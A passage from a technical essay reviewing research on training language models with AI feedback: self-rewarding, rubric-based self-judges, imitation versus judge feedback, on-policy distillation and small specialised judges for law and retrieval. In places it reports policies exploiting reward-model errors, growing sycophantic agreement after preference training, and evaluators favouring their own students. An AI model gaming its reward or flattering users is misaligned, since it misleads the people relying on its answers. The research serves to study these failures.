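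Those competitors are long obsolete, and a language model judge can prefer a wrong answer. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) also reports that self-rewarding had mostly improved instruction-following and did poorly on mathematics, so it has the model judge individual steps of a solution instead. Another extension, Meta-Rewarding, has the model judge its own judgments, so that it learns to judge as well as to write.

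Later experiments did produce gains in mathematics. In *RLSR* (2025), Qwen2.5 7B wrote integration problems, solved them, and was trained on its own verdicts on the solutions. It improved by 8% and passed GPT-4o's score of 42% before levelling off. *RLSR* attributes the plateau to the frozen judge and proposes updating the judge and policy together. That might help, but Song and colleagues updated their judges every round of repeated training, and the gap still disappeared.

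Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, offer a mathematical account of why repeated rounds can succeed. Their model never gives a verdict in words. Its reward for an answer is simply the logarithm of the probability it already assigns to that answer:

r_t(x, y) = log π_t(y | x).

Training on this reward makes likely answers more likely, whether or not they are right. With a drift penalty of β = 1, each round squares the probabilities and rescales them to sum to one. A model that gives one answer 60% and another 40% moves to 69% and 31% after the first round, 84% and 16% after the second, and 96% and 4% after the third.

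In the theory, success depends on how spread out the model's answers are at the start. Fu and colleagues measure this with κ₀, the average over prompts of one divided by the probability of the model's top answer. If the top answer always has probability one half, κ₀ is 2. If an answer is 100 tokens long and the model never gives a token more than 90%, κ₀ is at least 37,000. They prove that for some hard problems, a single round of self-rewarding must fail at a rate of roughly the square root of κ₀/n, where n is the number of training examples in the round. Failure means that the model still gives its own top answer a probability of one half or less.

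Their guarantee for T rounds needs several assumptions. The class of models must contain the one that training is aiming for. The top answer's probability must never fall below some minimum c, on any prompt or in any round, and it must always lead the runner-up by a fixed margin γ in log-probability. The drift setting β must also shrink as n grows. The share of prompts on which the final model gives its top answer a probability of 1 − δ or less is then at most, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors,

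(1 / (γδ√n)) · [ 1/√c + √κ₀ / (1 + √(nc))^((T−1)/2) ].

Failures become rarer with the square root of the number of examples per round, and learning is slower when the top answers are only slightly ahead of the rest. The second term in the brackets is the effect of a poor start, which shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds. Fu and colleagues conclude that self-rewarding works because early rounds make the model consistent with itself and it then learns efficiently in later rounds.

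The constants weaken that explanation. Since c is a minimum that includes the starting model, κ₀ cannot exceed 1/c. The term that disappears with more rounds is therefore never larger than the term that stays, and going from one round to infinitely many can at most halve the bound. So the theorem doesn't establish that many rounds are much better than one. It also guarantees only that the model becomes confident, so a model that becomes certain of the wrong drug dose still satisfies it. The theory describes how a model can settle on the answers it already favours, which is useful if those answers are usually right, as they may be in arithmetic, and harmful if they are not.

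### A self-judge with a list of criteria

The best recent evidence for self-judging in specialist fields comes from Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Grad2Reward*. They trained small policies on medical consultations and scientific questions, with a frozen copy of the starting policy as the judge. The judge checked an answer against one criterion at a time and output "True" if the answer met it and "False" otherwise. The weights of the criteria the answer met determined the reward.

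Normally, every token in an answer gets the same credit for that reward. Zhang and colleagues instead gave more of the reward to tokens that contributed more to the judge's verdict. They measured each token's contribution using the gradient, which shows how the probability of the verdict would change if the token's internal representation changed slightly. Computing the gradient requires access to the judge's weights, which developers always have when a model judges itself but seldom have when they rent a judge.

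To see what self-judging cost, they trained the same Qwen2.5 policy, with 1.5 billion parameters, under four judges.

| Judge | HealthBench (medical) | RaR-Medicine | ResearchQA | RaR-Science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 32.2 | 27.7 | 41.2 | 36.2 |
| The policy's own starting checkpoint | 44.5 | 35.5 | 55.0 | 43.3 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 45.3 | 36.6 | 55.6 | 43.1 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 43.7 | 34.5 | 56.8 | 43.6 |
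| Qwen3, 30 billion | 45.9 | 36.3 | 55.4 | 43.5 |

Averaged over the four tests, self-judging achieved about 94% of the improvement that the judge twenty times its size did. On the two medical tests it did slightly better than the Llama judge, although differences of a point could easily be chance. Part of the gain came from how the method divides the reward. The same policy reached 39.5 on HealthBench with ordinary GRPO and one reward for the whole answer.

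The judging criteria explain how this result can be reconciled with the finding that small models cannot judge themselves. Every question came with its own criteria. For a patient with kidney disease, one might be that the answer warns against a high-potassium diet. Writing that criterion requires medical knowledge, but checking whether an answer includes the warning is mostly a matter of reading. Because the criteria gave all four judges the specialist knowledge, a larger judge offered little further benefit.

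A 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model graded the trained policies using the same kind of criteria as the judge, so a high score means that a policy learned to satisfy those criteria. If the policy also learned to add dangerous advice that no criterion covered, the judge and the grader might both have missed it. Zhang and colleagues warn that in medicine and law the method depends heavily on the judge model's accuracy.

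### Self-judging at large developers

Developers of large models have used self-judging too, mostly for tasks without a checkable answer. In its December 2024 technical report on DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek describes using the model's own votes as feedback on open-ended questions, and credits Constitutional AI for the approach. In its July 2025 report on Kimi K2, Moonshot AI describes having the model compare pairs of its own answers against written rubrics. Moonshot kept training this judge during reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program could check, hoping that better judgment there would carry over to subjective questions.

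*AudioRSI* (2026), on a model that reasons about sound recordings, combines the two kinds of feedback within a single reward. The model gets one reward for reaching the correct answer, and a copy of it compares its lines of reasoning in pairs and adds a second, smaller or larger depending on a weight α:

total reward = outcome reward + α · average result against the other attempts.

Suppose four attempts all reach the correct answer. They all get the same outcome reward, so the policy would learn nothing from that reward alone. The model therefore also judges the attempts in pairs, with a win counting as 1 and a loss as 0. An attempt that wins all three of its comparisons gets an extra α, and one that wins a single comparison gets an extra α/3, which gives the policy a difference to learn from. Because the self-judge is choosing among answers already known to be correct, a bad verdict does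 much less damage than it would if the correct answer were unknown.

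## The case for copying a strong model's answers instead of using its judgments

A developer with access to a much stronger model can have it judge the policy's answers or write answers for the policy to imitate. In the second case, the stronger model is called a teacher, and the policy is trained by supervised fine-tuning, which raises the probability it gives to each successive token of the teacher's answer. Supporters think imitation makes better use of a strong model because the policy gets an example of a good answer, instead of only learning which of two possibly poor answers is better.

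In practice, the effects of copying a strong model's answers and using its judgments are hard to separate, because most models are trained to imitate answers from another source before a judge evaluates their own. If the judge is stronger than the source of those first answers, an improvement attributed to its feedback may be one that imitating the judge would also have produced.

### The mismatch between teacher and judge

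Sharma, Keh and colleagues tested this suspicion in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* (February 2024). At the time, open models commonly learned first from GPT-3.5's answers and then from the judgments of GPT-4, a clearly stronger model. The researchers took about 46,000 prompts from ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations that already contained GPT-3.5's answers, and had GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude answer the same prompts.

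Some policies only imitated the teacher's answers, using all the prompts. Others imitated answers to 10% of the prompts, then trained with AI feedback on the other 90%. Imitating on fewer prompts did little harm, since Llama 7B hardly improved when it imitated answers to all the prompts instead of 10%. In the feedback stage, GPT-4 or Claude compared an answer from the teacher with one from the policy, and the policy trained on these preferences with DPO. This worked better than comparing two answers from the policy.

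The test was AlpacaEval, in which an evaluator model compares a policy's answers to 805 instructions with those of an older OpenAI model. Sharma and colleagues used the same model and prompt for feedback and evaluation, so policies trained on that feedback were learning exactly the preferences used to score them.

When GPT-3.5 wrote the training answers, adding AI feedback raised the win rate by more than ten points, except when Llama 7B learned from GPT-4's feedback. But models trained only to imitate GPT-4's or Claude's answers did as well as the full pipeline or better, whatever the base model. When the same strong model supplied both the answers and the feedback, the feedback stage added little or nothing. Much of the apparent benefit of feedback had come from using a stronger model for the feedback than for the answers.

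The problem with the comparison remains even though these models are long obsolete. It could also affect Lee and colleagues' gains from a larger judge, since they first trained their policy to imitate ordinary Reddit summaries rather than the larger model's. Sharma and colleagues also argue that a language model can use more computation to compare two answers than to write a new one, because it has to read both first, whereas people find comparing easier.

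### Why feedback depends on what the policy already does

Llama 7B may have gained little from feedback because its answers made uninformative pairs, or because it couldn't learn much from any pairs. To find out which, Sharma and colleagues trained Llama on the pairs made with Mistral 7B's answers, and Mistral on those made with Llama's. The table gives the resulting win rates.

| Base model | Trained on pairs with Llama's answers | Trained on pairs with Mistral's answers |
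|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B | 45.0% | 47.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 68.5% | 71.1% |

Mistral led by 23.5 points on either dataset. Changing the dataset moved each model's win rate by only 2.6 points, which could easily be chance, since each rate has a standard error of about 1.7 points. The researchers suggest that a policy's gains from feedback depend more on what its base model learned in pretraining than on which answers the judge compares. But if the pairs followed the recipe of the main experiments, the teacher's answers were the same in both datasets, and the swap changed only the other answer in each pair. Mistral's lead also includes any advantage it had before feedback.

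Their second explanation is that the policy's own answers aren't good enough for feedback to work with. They illustrate it with a toy problem in which a model chooses one of 100 actions, ranked by reward. The teacher's choices centre on the 80th percentile and the policy's on the 40th. For imitation, the policy learns from 500,000 of the teacher's choices. For feedback, it makes 500,000 pairs of choices of its own, and the true reward decides which is better in each. A reward model r learns from those labels, and the researchers then calculate the best policy under the usual drift penalty:

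π(a) ∝ π_s(a) · exp( r(a) / β ), with β = 0.1,

where π_s(a) is the probability the policy gave action a at the start. Feedback improved the policy, but imitation earned a higher average reward, even though the labels contained no mistakes.

The formula shows why. Feedback multiplies the probability of each action by a factor that grows with its reward, so an action that starts at zero stays at zero, and a very rare one usually stays rare. A simplified version with invented numbers gives an idea of the sizes. Suppose the reward rises evenly from 0 to 1 across the hundred actions and the policy's choices form a bell curve around 40 with standard deviation s. Ignoring the ends of the scale, the reweighted choices form a bell curve of the same width, and its centre moves up by

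0.01 · s² / β = s² / 10.

If s is 8, the centre moves from 40 to about 46. A policy centred at 40 with that spread chooses an action at or above the 80th percentile less than once in a million tries, so even 500,000 pairs would probably contain no such action, though the teacher chooses them routinely. If s is 20, the centre moves to 80, which matches the teacher, and with any wider spread feedback works better than copying.

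In theory, reducing β to 0.016 would also take the narrower policy to 80. In practice, the result would depend on the reward model's scores for actions that hardly ever appeared in the labelled pairs, and the policy could easily exploit mistakes in those scores. A stronger judge wouldn't help here because the labels are already perfect. The policy needs to produce better answers for the judge to choose, and Sharma and colleagues expect feedback to overtake imitation once the policy's samples include actions above the teacher's usual level. A policy that only copies has no comparable way to surpass its teacher.

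The toy problem doesn't fully explain the language-model results, because every pair in the language-model experiments included an answer from the teacher, so the judge did have good answers to choose. But if GPT-4 nearly always preferred its own answer to the policy's, the feedback stage would have just trained the policy to imitate GPT-4 further, which may be why that stage added so little.

### One model's taste

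In the experiments where imitation did best, the same model wrote the answers and evaluated the results. Sharma and colleagues expected that using the same model as judge and evaluator would help feedback training, so they were surprised that imitation still did better. Later evidence suggests that sharing a model across these roles may have helped imitation more than feedback.

In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained one copy of Mistral 7B on GPT-4o's answers and another on Gemini 1.5 Flash's, then had GPT-4o and Gemini choose between the two copies' answers. Each favoured the copy that had learned from it. A copy's win rate under its own teacher was 23.6% higher than its average under the two judges, about what one would get if it won 62% of comparisons under its own teacher and 38% under the other. When the copies instead learned from GPT-4o's and Gemini's preferences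 between other models' answers, using DPO, the figure was only 5.2%.

An evaluator can therefore score a policy much higher for copying its answers than for learning from its judgments. The effect disappeared when GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 were the two teachers, and Li, Sun and colleagues did not test the older GPT-4 and Claude versions. Still, it could explain some of imitation's success on AlpacaEval. In a later test of the same kind, rewriting the answers to remove their style cut the bias from 17.5% to 9.0%, so the evaluators were partly rewarding a familiar writing style.

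### When there is no better teacher to copy

A more basic limit of imitation, which matters most to developers at the frontier, is that it moves a model towards the answers it copies but not beyond them. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison et al., 2025) shows this by counting bold section headings. Llama 3.2 3B used an average of 5.9 per answer. When it imitated answers with three headings, its average fell to 4.4. When it was trained with DPO to prefer answers with three headings over answers with two, the average rose to 81.1, and nearly every word became a heading. The pairs taught the model to use more headings rather than a particular number, so it went far beyond both examples. That would be useful if the preferred answers had better reasoning instead of more headings.

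The same thing happened at a realistic scale with Tülu 3, an open model with 8 billion parameters. Its developers had built preference pairs from the answers of much larger models and paid about $10,000 for GPT-4o to judge them. Geng and colleagues replaced these pairs with answers from two smaller Qwen2.5 models, with 3 billion and 1.5 billion parameters. They used no judge and always labeled the 3-billion model's answer as the preferred one. The policy's average score on eleven tests rose from 57.2 to 63.4, compared with 63.0 for the original data. It gained these six points even though the 3-billion model scored only 57.5, about the same as the policy before this training.

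Imitation helped the same policy only when the teacher was stronger. Even copying a 72-billion-parameter model's answers improved the policy less than training it to prefer the 3-billion model's answers. The comparison puts imitation at somewhat of a disadvantage, because the policy had already copied answers from strong models and people, but most policies have done so by the time feedback training begins. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report for the open model of the same name, reports a similar case in which further imitation of Qwen3 32B's answers lowered the model's score on every test, while training it to prefer those answers to Qwen3 0.6B's brought strong gains in mathematics and code.

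These results count against imitation, but they are weak evidence for using a strong judge. When Geng and colleagues asked GPT-4o to label their pairs, it agreed with the rule "the bigger model wins" 80.5% of the time, and training on its labels gave an average of 62.9, slightly below the rule's 63.4. A judge may still catch problems that such averages don't measure. *Olmo 3*'s preference data combined GPT-judged pairs with pairs that favored a strong model's answer over a weak one's, and the 7-billion-parameter version became more than twice as likely to agree sycophantically with users after training on it. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) found less of this sycophancy when the model trained only on the GPT-judged pairs than when it trained only on the strong-over-weak pairs.

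### One teacher answer per prompt

Some newer methods take answers from the strong model and have the policy do the judging. *Positive-Unlabeled Reinforcement Learning Distillation for On-Premise Small Models* (Kou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents one for organisations that run small models on their own computers. The strong model writes one answer to each prompt instead of judging every attempt, and the policy scores its own attempts using that answer, called the anchor, as a reference.

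The policy also scores the anchor, and each attempt's margin r_k is its own score minus the anchor's. The attempt then gets a weight

w_k ∝ σ(γ·r_k) · exp(r_k / τ),

where γ and τ control how sharply the weights favour the best attempts. Take γ = 1, τ = 1.2 and three attempts that score 0, 1 and 3 points below the anchor. After rescaling to sum to one, their weights are about 0.81, 0.19 and 0.01. Training moves the policy's relative probabilities for the three attempts towards these weights. A good answer that differs from the anchor can still earn a high weight, which pure imitation would not allow.

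Kou and colleagues compared ways to continue training after a first round of imitation. The table shows how often Qwen2.5 7B's answers then beat GPT-4o's, as judged by a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model.

| Second stage of training | A writing task | Geometry |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.8% | 61.3% |
| More imitation of the teacher | 35.2% | 67.8% |
| DPO, always preferring the teacher's answer to the policy's | 49.2% | 45.7% |
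| Self-judging without an anchor | 54.3% | 63.8% |
| Self-judging with an anchor, ordinary GRPO | 50.8% | 62.8% |
| Self-judging with an anchor and the weights above | 58.8% | 72.4% |

More imitation badly hurt the writing but helped with geometry, where copying a worked solution presumably teaches the policy something it couldn't yet do. The full method did best on both tasks. It is less clear that the anchor caused this, because self-judging without one did slightly better than self-judging with one under ordinary GRPO. The gain may come more from how the method turns scores into training weights. Kou and colleagues also didn't include a policy trained with the teacher judging each attempt, so the results show that the method needs few resources but not that it matches a strong judge.

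### A teacher that grades every token

On-policy distillation combines the two roles more closely. The policy writes an answer, and the teacher grades each token by how likely the teacher would have been to write it. *On-Policy Distillation* (2025), a post from the AI company Thinking Machines, explains that a policy trained only to imitate a teacher's answers never practises recovering from mistakes the teacher doesn't make, so one early error can lead to others in a long answer. The policy may also pick up the teacher's style and confidence without the accuracy. Ordinary reinforcement learning does use the policy's own answers, but its reward doesn't show where the mistake was.

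The grade for a token is

A = log π_T(token) − log π(token),

where π_T is the teacher and π the policy, and both have read the same text up to that point. If the policy gave a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.05, the grade is −2.3 and training makes the token less likely. If the teacher gives it 0.8, the grade is +0.47. In one of the post's examples, a small model treated a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan as plain arithmetic. The teacher penalised the tokens that began the mistaken lines of reasoning. It did not penalise the wrong final answer, which was predictable from everything before it.

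On-policy distillation can take much less compute than reinforcement learning. Qwen's developers used reinforcement learning to raise an 8-billion-parameter model's score on a set of competition mathematics problems from 55.0% to 67.6%, which took 17,920 GPU hours. On-policy distillation reached 74.4% in about 1,800 GPU hours. Thinking Machines got a similar improvement with a model of that size and found that Qwen3 8B was a slightly better teacher than Qwen3 32B. However, reinforcement learning on mathematics usually rewards a correct final answer, so these figures don't show how distillation compares with training on a good judge's preferences.

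On-policy distillation also shares the main weakness of feedback. It grades only tokens the policy has produced, so it cannot easily introduce facts the policy doesn't know. Thinking Machines faced this problem when building an assistant for its internal documents. Qwen3 8B could answer only 18% of questions about them. Training directly on the documents raised that to 43%, but the model's score for following instructions fell from 85% to 45%. Mixing ordinary chat into the training data gave 36% and 79%. Thinking Machines then used on-policy distillation to restore instruction following, with the original Qwen3 8B as teacher, and the scores rose to 41% and 83%. That teacher had never seen the documents, so the knowledge came from the earlier training on them.

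A stronger teacher can also fail where a weaker one succeeds. In *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy with each of two teachers. One was the same model after further reinforcement learning, and the policy closed more than 80% of the gap to it. The other had 7 billion parameters and scored slightly higher on mathematics, but the policy didn't improve at all. Poor judgment doesn't explain the failure, because the larger teacher's average grades separated correct from incorrect answers about as well as the smaller one's (0.75 against 0.73, where 0.5 is chance). Li, Zuo and colleagues conclude that the teacher must reason in a similar way to the policy and have abilities the policy didn't encounter in training. When their reasoning styles differ, it helps to first train the policy to copy the teacher's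 answers, so copying is still useful before on-policy distillation.

This kind of training also has practical limits, because the developer needs the teacher's probabilities for the policy's tokens, whereas imitation needs only text. According to *Miles v0.1* (2026), which describes a system for such training, the teacher must split text into the same tokens as the policy, although *Breaking the Tokenizer Barrier* (2026) extends the method across model families. But the teacher doesn't have to be a stronger model. In *Self-Distilled Reasoner* (2026), the same model serves as policy and teacher, but only the teacher sees the correct solution, which it reads before grading the policy's attempt token by token.

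Information of this kind can also improve a strong teacher. Zhao and Yu (2026), in *Capable Teacher, Myopic Scorer*, studied agents that carry out household, shopping and science tasks in simulated environments with a limited number of turns. They had a 9-billion-parameter teacher take over from a 4-billion-parameter policy at the points where the two disagreed most. From those points, the teacher completed more tasks than the policy did, 44% against 40% in the household environment and 28% against 19% in the science one. Yet the teacher's grades did not penalize the policy's delays, because one more look around the room is reasonable by itself and a token's grade does not reflect how few turns are left.

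When Zhao and Yu showed the teacher one of its own successful continuations, the teacher marked down the policy's hedging and searching much more than the rest of the policy's reasoning. They then trained the teacher to give these grades without seeing the continuation. A 4-billion-parameter policy trained on the new grades completed 82% of the household tasks, compared with 66% under ordinary on-policy distillation and 63% for the original teacher acting alone.

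## The case for a small judge trained on the task

Zhao and Yu made their teacher more useful by training it for the tasks it was grading, without making it larger. A judge can improve in the same way. A small model trained on thousands of comparisons from one kind of task may judge that task better than a much larger model that is only prompted, and it costs far less to run on every answer a policy generates. Supporters of this view think the right training data matter more than size, both for everyday preferences and for specialist fields.

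### A judge with 125 million parameters

In *Your Weak LLM Is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment*, Tao and Li (2024) tested an extreme version of this idea. They started with about 100,000 pairs of chatbot answers in which crowdworkers had marked the more helpful and harmless one, and hid the labels on some of the pairs. They trained OPT-125M, a 2022 model with 125 million parameters, on the pairs that were still labelled, then used it to label the others.

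This judge never writes a verdict. Tao and Li trained it with DPO and measured its preference by how much that training had changed the probability of each answer:

r(x, y) = β · log( π_w(y | x) / π_0(y | x) ),

where π_w is the small model after DPO and π_0 is the same model just before it. Suppose DPO doubled the probability of answer A and halved that of answer B. With β = 0.1, the scores are about 0.07 and −0.07, so the judge labels A the winner. Larger policies first imitated the winning answers and then trained on the labelled pairs with DPO. For comparison, Tao and Li trained other policies on the same pairs with the original human labels.

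Policies with 1.3 to 13 billion parameters did as well with the small judge's labels as with the human ones, or slightly better. The same was true for policies built on Llama 2, Mistral and Gemma, and for policies that summarised Reddit posts. The result hardly changed when the judge learned from a sixteenth of the labels, or about 6,000. Two larger judges trained on the same human labels, a 1.3-billion-parameter OPT model and Llama 3 8B, produced policies about as good as the smallest judge did. GPT-4, using Lee and colleagues' prompt, produced a worse policy.

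### How much the labels mattered

Policies trained on the judge's labels matched those trained on human labels but did not clearly beat them. Over five random splits of the data, the 1.3-billion-parameter policy averaged 4.81 on the gold measure with the judge's labels and 4.67 with human labels. The variances were 0.12 and 0.14, so the difference could easily be chance. When GPT-4 compared the two kinds of policy on 100 prompts, neither clearly won.

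A more serious problem is that the labels may not have mattered much. The small judge agreed with the crowdworkers on only 60.6% of pairs. Tao and Li trained one policy on the pairs where the judge and the crowdworkers agreed, and another on the rest.

| Labels used to train the 1.3-billion policy | Average score on the gold measure |
|---|---|
| None (before training) | 2.2 |
| Human labels | 4.63 |
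| All the small judge's labels | 4.84 |
| Only those that agreed with the human label | 4.78 |
| Only those that contradicted the human label | 4.01 |

The last policy learned the opposite of the human preference on every pair and still made more than two thirds of the full gain. The gold measure also scored the judge's choices on those pairs lower on average, at 5.17 against 5.53 for the other answers. Imitation probably explains part of the gain, since both answers scored far above the untrained policy's average and copying the worse one was still an improvement. If a policy can gain this much from labels that are more often wrong than right, the experiment is a poor test of whether an 8-billion-parameter judge labels better than a 125-million-parameter one.

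Tao and Li blame the human labels instead. In one example, a user asked which vegetables offer the most health benefits. The crowdworker preferred a reply that only asked what the user meant, while the judge preferred one that recommended kale, broccoli, cauliflower and cabbage. The gold measure agreed with the judge in 44% of such disagreements, roughly what one would expect if the two answers were usually about equally good. When Tao and Li asked GPT-4 about each pair ten times, it gave its more common answer 66% of the time on these pairs, compared with 84% on pairs where the judge and the crowdworker agreed. The small judge's mistakes were therefore mostly on pairs where the choice made little difference.

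The gold measure was itself a reward model with 7 billion parameters. Two other reward models gave the same result, but all three could be biased toward the same superficial qualities. The comparison with GPT-4 was also uneven, because the small judge was trained on thousands of these crowdworkers' choices while GPT-4 had only a prompt. The small judge's better performance is therefore evidence that suitable labels help, but not that size is unimportant.

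In later experiments, the size of a trained judge mattered. Raychev and colleagues trained all their judges on labels from the same source, and the larger ones produced clearly better writing policies. In mathematics, the training that improved Whitehouse and colleagues' 32-billion-parameter judge did not help their 1.7-billion-parameter one. A judge may need some minimum ability before training on the task helps.

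### Checking an answer against its sources

Specialist work often involves checking an answer against documents. In retrieval-augmented generation, a search finds documents that seem relevant, and the model has to answer from them or admit that they don't contain the answer. In *RAGferee* (2025), Coman, Sorodoc and colleagues trained judges to assess such responses, using only 4,000 pairs of them. They took questions from a public dataset, had several open models answer them, and used DeepSeek-V3 to mark which answers addressed the question and kept to the documents. Some pairs contained a faithful answer and an unfaithful one, and others contained an honest refusal and an invented answer.

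The main test was ContextualJudgeBench, which has 2,000 pairs of answers. Most of the new judges give each answer a score, so guessing gets 50% of pairs right. Other judges read both answers and name a winner, and they get credit only if they pick the right answer whichever order the two appear in, so guessing gets 25%.

| Judge | Pairs used in training | How it judges | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
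| RAGferee, 24 billion parameters | 4,000 | Scores each answer | 75.2% |
| RAGferee, 7 billion | 4,000 | Scores each answer | 70.0% |
| Skywork, 27 billion | 80,000, general | Scores each answer | 59.7% |
| InternLM-2, 20 billion | 2.4 million, general | Scores each answer | 57.0% |
| OpenAI o1 | None, prompted | Names a winner | 55.3% |
| RAGferee, 14 billion | 4,000 | Names a winner | 53.9% |
| SFRJudge, 70 billion | 680,000, general | Names a winner | 51.4% |
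| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | None, prompted | Names a winner | 37.3% |

Among judges that give scores, the specialised ones did much better than the general ones, even though one general judge was trained on 600 times as many comparisons. Training on general preference data even did some harm. When the documents didn't contain the answer, an 8-billion-parameter Skywork judge preferred the honest refusal only 8% of the time, while the 24-billion-parameter RAGferee judge did so 82% of the time. The specialised judges needed the retrieved documents in training, as those trained on pairs without them scored no higher than 57%.

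It is less clear that the specialised judges beat o1, a reasoning model from 2024. Suppose each judge reliably gets some pairs right and guesses on the rest. The best RAGferee judge's score of 75.2% would then mean that it reliably gets about 50% of pairs right. For o1, which scored 55.3%, the figure would be about 40% if it guesses at random, but the full 55.3% if it always picks the same position when unsure, because it then gets no credit for those pairs. The fairer comparison is with the 14-billion-parameter RAGferee judge that names a winner. It finished just behind o1, which is still impressive for a model that scored 37.3% before training.

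On a second test of the same task, RAG-RewardBench, the specialised judges scored 59% to 63%, while the general reward models scored 67% to 74%. Coman and colleagues argue that the test is at fault, because general reward models lost only three to five points without its documents. They may be right, but a developer can't assume that the judges' advantage will carry over to other documents and questions. Coman and colleagues also didn't compare DeepSeek-V3's labels with human ones or use their judges to train a policy.

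The same approach has worked in law. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (Franzone, Noël and colleagues, 2026) used 100 expert-written questions about criminal law in the Australian state of Victoria to build 1,220 answer pairs. Some pairs lacked the passages needed to answer the question, so the right response was to decline. Training small judges on 940 of these pairs, together with general pairs about retrieved documents, raised accuracy by up to 25.6 points. The researchers first had to balance the lengths of the answers, because many untrained judges favoured the shorter one.

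Judges trained mainly on Victorian criminal law also improved by up to 16.2 points on questions about American housing statutes. They can't have learned American housing law from the Victorian material, so they presumably got better at comparing an answer with a legal text, which is more a reading skill than legal knowledge. The test contained only 156 pairs, but the gains are too large to dismiss as noise. The labels came from another language model, which had the reference answers for part of the labeling.

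### Adapting a judge with a few hundred examples

Few hospitals or law firms could pay experts to label 100,000 pairs. In *JudgePanel*, Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) propose adapting an existing judge to a new field with 200 to 500 human-labelled samples. They first had a panel of strong models discuss about 20,000 pairs of chatbot answers that people had already compared, and kept 8,500 discussions that ended with the human's choice. Qwen3 14B learned to write such discussions, playing every member of the panel before giving a verdict. Reinforcement learning then rewarded correct verdicts and discussions in which a change of mind led to the right answer.

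To adapt the judge, a developer runs the panel on the new samples and fine-tunes the judge on the resulting discussions. The fine-tuning takes about five minutes on eight large GPUs. The table shows accuracy on four tests of judges.

| Judge | JudgeBench | RewardBench | RM-Bench | PPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Critic, 70 billion parameters | 65.8% | 90.5% | 74.5% | 40.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled into Llama, 70 billion | 67.1% | 89.9% | 85.2% | 42.9% |
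| JudgePanel, 14 billion | 74.5% | 91.3% | 87.5% | 45.6% |
| JudgePanel after adaptation | 77.9% | 93.3% | 90.0% | 46.7% |

Most of the improvement came before adaptation. The untrained Qwen3 14B scored 86.2% on RewardBench and 72.3% on RM-Bench. General training added about 5 and 15 points, and adaptation then added 2.0 and 2.5. The discussions seem to have helped, since the same model scored 83.8% on RM-Bench when it learned from the whole discussion and 76.3% when it was fine-tuned on verdicts alone. The comparison doesn't include any of the leading commercial models of 2026, and the panel that the small judge imitates still did better on both tests for which Qian and colleagues report the panel's score.

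These results don't yet show that the method works for medicine or law. The "new fields" were the four general tests in the table, and the adaptation samples came from datasets related to each test. For some samples, Qwen2.5 72B wrote the wrong answers because the source contained only correct ones.

The method also discards every sample that the panel judges incorrectly. If a physician rightly prefers one treatment plan and the panel picks the other, that pair is the most useful in the set because it contains knowledge the panel lacks, but the small judge is never trained on it. Training directly on the experts' verdicts would keep such pairs. Qian and colleagues suggest this as future work, mainly because it would remove the need for the panel.

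### Legal answers and the best general models

The strongest recent evidence against small specialised judges also comes from law. *LEGALREWARDBENCH* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on 1,331 pairs of answers about Chinese law, in tasks ranging from reciting a statute to drafting an indictment. (It is unrelated to Franzone and colleagues' benchmark of the same name.) Claude Opus 4.7 was the most accurate judge, at 86.9%, followed by Claude Opus 4.5 at 85.0% and GPT-5.5 at 83.7%. The best fine-tuned judge, with 8 billion parameters, reached 78.3%. Huang, Zhou and colleagues conclude that strong general models are currently the most robust judges of legal answers and that training on general preferences transfers poorly to law.

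The first conclusion fits their results better than the second. None of the fine-tuned judges had more than 8 billion parameters, so comparing them with Claude mixes the effects of training and size. The table instead uses their results to compare two kinds of training in models of the same size and family.

| Model | No judge training | General preferences | 39,000 legal pairs, gives scores | 39,000 legal pairs, writes verdicts |
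|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 75.7% | 78.1% | 73.0% | 79.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 65.8% | 68.2% | 72.6% | 70.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.4% | 70.9% | not tested | not tested |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 56.2% | 71.4% | not tested | not tested |

General preference training helped in all four cases, adding 15 points for the smallest model, but an older Skywork judge built on Llama 3.1 8B did no better than the model it started from. Still, the results suggest that training improves a small judge without closing the gap to a much stronger one.

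Training on 39,000 legal pairs did not reliably improve the judges. GPT-5.2 had labelled the pairs with access to the correct answers, so gaps in its legal knowledge probably don't explain the inconsistency. The older Qwen2.5 gained five to seven points, while Qwen3 gained three when trained to write verdicts and lost nearly three when trained to give scores. Showing the untrained Qwen3 8B a correct answer worked better than either kind of training, raising it to 82.3%.

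The benchmark may favour strong general models because of how Huang, Zhou and colleagues built it. For most tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored the answers against criteria written by legal annotators. Five master's students in law then checked the resulting pairs, and the researchers kept only those where the students agreed with the automatic scores. As in JudgePanel, this filtering removes cases where a strong model misjudged the law and a person noticed. When annotators rechecked 5% of the final pairs, they agreed with each other only about 79% of the time, so small differences between the leading judges may mean little.

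The researchers also tested whether a judge's accuracy on the benchmark leads to better answers. Qwen3 4B wrote four answers to each of 100 questions from two other legal tests, and each judge picked one answer per question. With one answer and no judge, the average score was 51.0. An 8-billion-parameter Skywork judge raised it to 52.4 and Claude Opus 4.5 raised it to 54.3. Ten judges ranked in almost the same order as on the benchmark. This is best-of-N sampling and not policy training, but it gives some idea of how much the stronger judge's extra accuracy improves the answers.

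### Trained judges and newer models

A trained judge learns from the answers of particular models, which newer models soon replace. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, measured how much this matters. They divided nine models into a weaker, mostly older group, which solved 17% to 26% of a set of hard mathematics problems on the first attempt, and a stronger group, which solved 42% to 50%. They trained judges with 8 and 24 billion parameters to tell a correct answer from an incorrect one by the same model.

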